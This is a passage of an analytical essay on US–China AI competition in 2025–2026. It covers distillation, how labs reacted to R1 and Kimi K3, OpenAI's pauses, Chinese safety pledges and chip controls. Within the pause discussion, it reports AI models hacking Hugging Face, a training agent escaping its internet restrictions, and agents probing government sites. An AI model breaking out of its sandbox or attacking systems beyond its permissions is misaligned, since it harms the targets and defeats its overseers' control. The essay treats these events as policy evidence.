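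Nobody has measured these shares, and Chinese labs might do more original research if copying stopped helping them. But if the model is right, a capability rule could slow both countries even though only one follows it. The rule wouldn't have to limit what Western labs train in private, since other companies can't distil a model they can't use.

Anthropic would rather stop the copying than hold back its models. It argues that curbing distillation could materially extend the American lead, and that tighter chip controls would help because distillation takes computing power. If this worked, it would bring much of the benefit of a pause without one. But resellers replace banned accounts with new ones, and one network ran more than 20,000 at once. Lawfare doubted that the White House's plan would frighten Chinese labs. A company that sells to millions of people it doesn't know will struggle to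 keep out every imitator, and Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

If Chinese labs depend little on Western models, they would keep nearly their current pace during a pause, and Western labs would gain little beyond their existing lead. The loop objection would also be much weaker, and a Chinese release should count as much as an American one. American companies would have trouble arguing both that Chinese labs depend heavily on their models and that holding those models back would make no difference.

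Chinese labs' capabilities are probably partly copied and partly their own, in proportions that differ by lab. DeepSeek's experiments suggest that it could have made a reasoning model without copying one, while MiniMax seems to have relied heavily on Claude. Chinese models appeared to fall further behind in autumn 2026, during a crackdown on distillation. This is consistent with substantial dependence on Western models, but limits on chips could also explain it.

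### A copied model is still dangerous

A model's origin makes no difference to someone attacked with it. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes military researchers in China using outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems. Anthropic warns that copies are unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards, so a copy could be easier to misuse than its source. A lab with a rule about safeguards or marginal risk should therefore count copied models in full under that rule, even if its capability rule ignores them.

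It should also count the copies that its own release will make possible. A closed model with good filters may give attackers no new abilities on the day it comes out, but an open-weight copy could give them some a few months later. How much capability the copy picks up probably depends on what the original model will answer. Kimi K3 rivalled Fable 5 at some kinds of coding but was far behind the best American models at hacking. Refusals may have kept that skill from being copied, or Moonshot may not have tried to get it.

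Anthropic's own policy contains a version of the loop. Its promise to delay a highly capable model when it is far ahead lapses if a competitor will soon have one too. Suppose a Chinese lab could build such a model soon only by distilling Anthropic's. Releasing the model would then create the competitor that makes the promise lapse. The promise restrains Anthropic in this case only if the company asks how close the Chinese lab would be without the release.

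## How labs on each side have responded to the other's releases and pauses

Critics of matching the frontier expect labs to speed up when a foreign rival catches up, while defenders expect Chinese labs to carry on when Western labs hold back. The releases of R1 and Kimi K3 give some evidence about whether labs speed up. There is much less evidence about how Chinese labs respond when Western labs hold back, because OpenAI's broad pauses in 2026 lasted two weeks at most and Anthropic, its closest rival, did not join them.

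### The weeks after R1

On 28 January 2025, eight days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "an impressive model", particularly for the price. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* reported that he also promised much better models and said "we will pull up some releases". This is the most direct evidence that a Chinese release led an American lab to speed up its own releases.

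But Altman also wrote that OpenAI was mostly excited to keep working through its research roadmap, according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*. And he had already told his followers on 20 January, before R1 became famous, that OpenAI had "some very cool stuff" for them, in a post quoted by Futurism. To see what R1 changed, it helps to compare what the labs did next with what they had planned:

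| Date in 2025 | What the lab did | Planned before R1? | Evidence that R1 changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | OpenAI launched o3-mini | Yes | None for the date |
| 31 January | OpenAI priced o3-mini well below o1-mini and gave free users access | A cheap model, yes; the exact terms are unknown | Weak |
| 6 February | OpenAI showed users more of o3-mini's reasoning | Apparently not | Strong |
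| 24 February | Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost certainly | None |
| 5 August | OpenAI released gpt-oss with open weights | Apparently not | Fairly strong |

OpenAI had announced o3-mini on 20 December and planned to launch it around the end of January. On 17 January Altman said it was about two weeks away, and it came out exactly two weeks later, so R1 can't have moved the date by more than a few days. BGR guessed that the releases Altman meant to bring forward included the full o3, which OpenAI had also announced in December. Altman had originally said o3 would follow shortly after o3-mini, but it didn't come out until 16 April.

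OpenAI charged $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini, compared with $12 for the older o1-mini and $2.19 for DeepSeek's R1. Three days after R1's release, Altman announced that free users would get o3-mini as well. Although both decisions look like responses to a cheap competitor, OpenAI had already presented o3-mini as a low-cost model in December, and it left the price of o1 at $60. In a price war with DeepSeek, it would probably have cut o1's price first, since R1 matched that model.

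The evidence is much better for visible reasoning, which OpenAI had withheld with o1. In a Reddit Q&A on 31 January, Altman said OpenAI would soon show a more detailed version of its models' reasoning, and he credited R1 with changing the company's mind. OpenAI did so for o3-mini within a week, though users still saw an edited version of the raw text.

In the same session Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a new strategy. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) connected the remark to the shock of DeepSeek. OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. It announced plans for a new open-weight model in March and released gpt-oss in August. Meta and Mistral had published strong open models for years and OpenAI had not followed, so R1 was probably an important cause of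 the change, though perhaps not the only one.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model, five weeks after DeepSeek released R1. That was just about enough time to copy DeepSeek's training method, because the 147,000 GPU-hours R1 needed would take only 12 days on 500 GPUs. But Amodei says Anthropic already knew that this kind of training worked, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have been well under way when R1 came out. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens, the same as for the previous Sonnet, so R1 had no visible effect on its prices.

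R1 clearly made OpenAI more open and may have led it to lower its prices, but there is little sign that it led labs to release stronger models sooner. This fits R1's strengths, which were price and openness rather than capability. However, the comparison covers only products that were nearly ready. R1 could have led labs to spend more on reasoning models that appeared a year later, and their launch schedules for early 2025 wouldn't show it.

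Chinese labs were also reacting to each other. Alibaba released its Qwen2.5-Max model on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of China is on holiday. It probably chose that day because DeepSeek's success had put it under pressure.

### After Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a week, people in Washington were debating how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the US, and how to get more of the world to use American AI. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. That was probably too pessimistic, since Kimi K3 was four or five months behind on the broadest index. Alibaba, which owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, had also just released a new model, so the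 alarm in Washington was not a reaction to Kimi K3 alone.

Restricting access to American models would mean holding some back, while promoting American AI abroad might mean releasing more. Not every proposal in the debate therefore favored the additional releases that critics of racing fear.

Some of that month's events can't have been responses to Kimi K3. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to promote American AI products and to describe efforts to build rival systems from scratch as a waste of money. His cable was dated 16 July, the day Moonshot announced the model, according to Hajdari (2026) in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*. A day later in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping unveiled the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which must have taken months to prepare. Its 29 founding members included no major Western democracy.

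The disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in makes it even harder to tell what people in the industry were responding to. On 21 July, five days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible for the break-in. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then signed a petition asking the US government to help "pace" the industry. They were responding to the break-in rather than to Moonshot.

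Ricky Ho, an investor quoted by Common Dreams, read OpenAI's proposal for a standard federal safety review as part of an argument that America needed a coherent strategy for keeping its lead, now that Kimi K3 had shown how fast China was advancing. He may be right about OpenAI's motives, but OpenAI's models had just hacked another firm, which gave the company an obvious reason to talk about safety reviews regardless of Chinese competition.

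The clearest official response to Kimi K3 came in September, when the security agencies accused Moonshot of training it on Fable 5's output, though the White House had been complaining about distillation since April. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Anthropic had asked the government in May to close the gap involving foreign data centres, and a scandal involving Nvidia had since drawn attention to chip exports. Kimi K3 may have added to the pressure, but nobody can tell by how much.

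American labs hardly needed to catch up with Kimi K3, because Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already on the market and were stronger overall. There is no clear case of a lab bringing a launch forward because of Kimi K3, and OpenAI slowed down in the weeks right after its release. American labs did release models in quick succession that autumn, but they were also competing with each other, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public.

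### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the pause mainly to the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that the company's unreleased Astra model might be Critical for hacking. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued.

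OpenAI paused parts of its development over safety for the first time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It was following its Preparedness Framework, which had committed it to pausing once a model reached the Critical level.

The second pause began with another security failure. On 20 September, an agent in training got past the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. The pause ended on 1 October.

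There is no sign that a Chinese lab slowed down, sped up or commented because of either pause. On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with him. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded two days later that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). A Bloomberg reporter asked him to elaborate and to say how China assessed the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons. Guo replied on 15 September that China had noted the remarks from people in the American industry, according to Sina's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026).

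Omdia, a technology research firm, believes Beijing saw these calls as an attempt to secure an American advantage, according to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*. Beijing had some grounds for this view, because Amodei had paired the slowdown with tighter chip controls, which would have reduced China's access to chips as well as slowing its development. China's rejection of that package doesn't show how it would respond to an offer to slow down on equal terms.

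OpenAI's pauses were also too short to test anything. The best models gain about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. If OpenAI had made no progress at all during the pauses, it would have lost

14 × 14/365 ≈ 0.5 points in the summer, and 14 × 11/365 ≈ 0.4 points in September.

Epoch AI's 90% range for Kimi K3's score is 5 points wide, so Chinese labs could have paused for as long as OpenAI did without anyone seeing it in their models.

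Chinese labs had little opportunity to join OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI announced its two-week summer pause after it had ended, and it disclosed the wider September pause around the 25th and lifted it within a week. It asked for nothing in return. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI would resume training once it was confident in its new safeguards. A Chinese lab therefore couldn't have prolonged the pause by stopping too.

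Anthropic didn't stop either. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic answers to the same government as OpenAI, and its chief executive soon called for a slowdown himself. Its decision to carry on in August is little evidence of whether it would honour a joint pause, and the same is true of DeepSeek and Moonshot.

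Chinese labs could have been following a matching rule themselves. They were still several months behind, so the strict rule would have allowed them to keep improving throughout both pauses. To show whether they would hold back, a pause would have to last until they caught up, which would take at least four to seven months on the usual estimates. It would also have to include all the leading American labs, since a pause at OpenAI doesn't stop Anthropic from moving the frontier.

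### What Chinese labs have promised

Zhipu has made the strongest promise. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. In extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds, even if their competitors were careless. But Zhipu missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing its framework, and without the thresholds nobody outside the company could tell when it would have to stop.

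In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with government support. They promised to set up teams to manage risks, test their models for dangers, protect data and be more open about what their models can and can't do. DeepSeek signed less than a month before it released R1. The Chinese commitments overlap heavily with the Seoul commitments, but they don't set a level of danger at which a company has to stop.

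In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a more detailed risk framework with Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings, and its "red lines" are limits beyond which a developer should suspend deployment, development or both. The framework covers hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, among other dangers. The laboratory's researchers tested recent Chinese and Western models and found that some had crossed a yellow line but none had crossed a red one. The framework doesn't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot.

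The Chinese government can already hold models back. Developers must pass its safety and content reviews before they release a model, although the rules don't cover later changes, according to Hajdari. The American government's review process was still voluntary in August 2026. China has mostly used this power to control content, but it would not need a new law to delay a dangerous model.

No leading Chinese lab is known to have promised to stay behind the frontier or to stop if Western labs do, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all say they want to build human-level AI. Western labs have the same ambition, and Anthropic reportedly disowns the promise only to match the frontier. In their written policies, the two sides differ more in how detailed and binding their safeguard rules are than in whether they would let a competitor stay ahead.

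### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials talked about AI several times in 2026. They held what China called "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During the visit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

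The U.S. and Chinese governments issued nearly identical official statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The main difference was that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, neither government explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what it would have to tell the other. An escaped model like the one that attacked Hugging Face would be an obvious candidate, but a government might not want to admit to one.

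On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as also wanting to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology." Their dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

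Two weeks before the September summit, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He warned that models from around the world, including open ones, would increasingly approach the frontier. He concluded that governments should set safeguards soon, not that OpenAI should release stronger models faster.

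Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AsiaOne quotes no Chinese account of the new agreement, and neither government has explained how the other could check that the agreement was being kept.

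All of these agreements are about safeguards. They show that Beijing will discuss tests, accidents and human control with Washington, but not that it would slow down. In the week of the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot". OpenAI disclosed its wider pause as Xi's visit was ending, too late for either government to use it in the talks.

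Amodei has argued that if companies in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". China's actions in 2026 are consistent with that but don't test it, because the democracies didn't stop. After the agreement in Shenzhen, Bessent still regarded America's technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A Chinese official who wanted a slowdown would have trouble persuading colleagues that the United States would join it.

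### Unwilling, or short of chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. If he was right, DeepSeek didn't choose to trail American labs. A lab that can't build a stronger model isn't showing restraint by not releasing one, so the fact that Chinese models have arrived a few months late for years doesn't show whether Chinese labs would choose to wait.

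A shortage of chips could also make labs look more careless than they want to be. Industry observers told Euronews that many Chinese labs lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability instead. Good safeguards do use a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much as the work it monitors, and a lab without spare chips has to take that from its research or its customers. This makes safety harder for Chinese labs but doesn't fully excuse them, because a lab that puts nearly all its scarce chips into capability is still making a choice.

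Decisions that need little computing power are better evidence of what labs want. Zhipu needed no extra chips to publish its safety framework on time, so its failure to do so suggests a lack of interest. Moonshot could have kept Kimi K3's weights private, but planned to publish them within two weeks of announcing the model. That plan may partly reflect the chip shortage, because publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips. Xi was also urging countries to embrace open-source AI that week, so Moonshot was doing what its government wanted.

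In November 2026, Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced American chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence. Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". If he was right, the Chinese government was accepting slower progress in AI to become independent of American suppliers.

Bessent was defending his government's chip policy, though, and the weak orders could have other causes. Chinese labs may have been getting better chips through smugglers or foreign data centres, as Anthropic alleges. China might also be preparing for a longer race, in which a country that makes its own chips would have an advantage.

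A chip shortage in China would increase the time gained by a Western pause, even if Chinese labs refused to join it. That extra time would shrink as Chinese chip factories improved.
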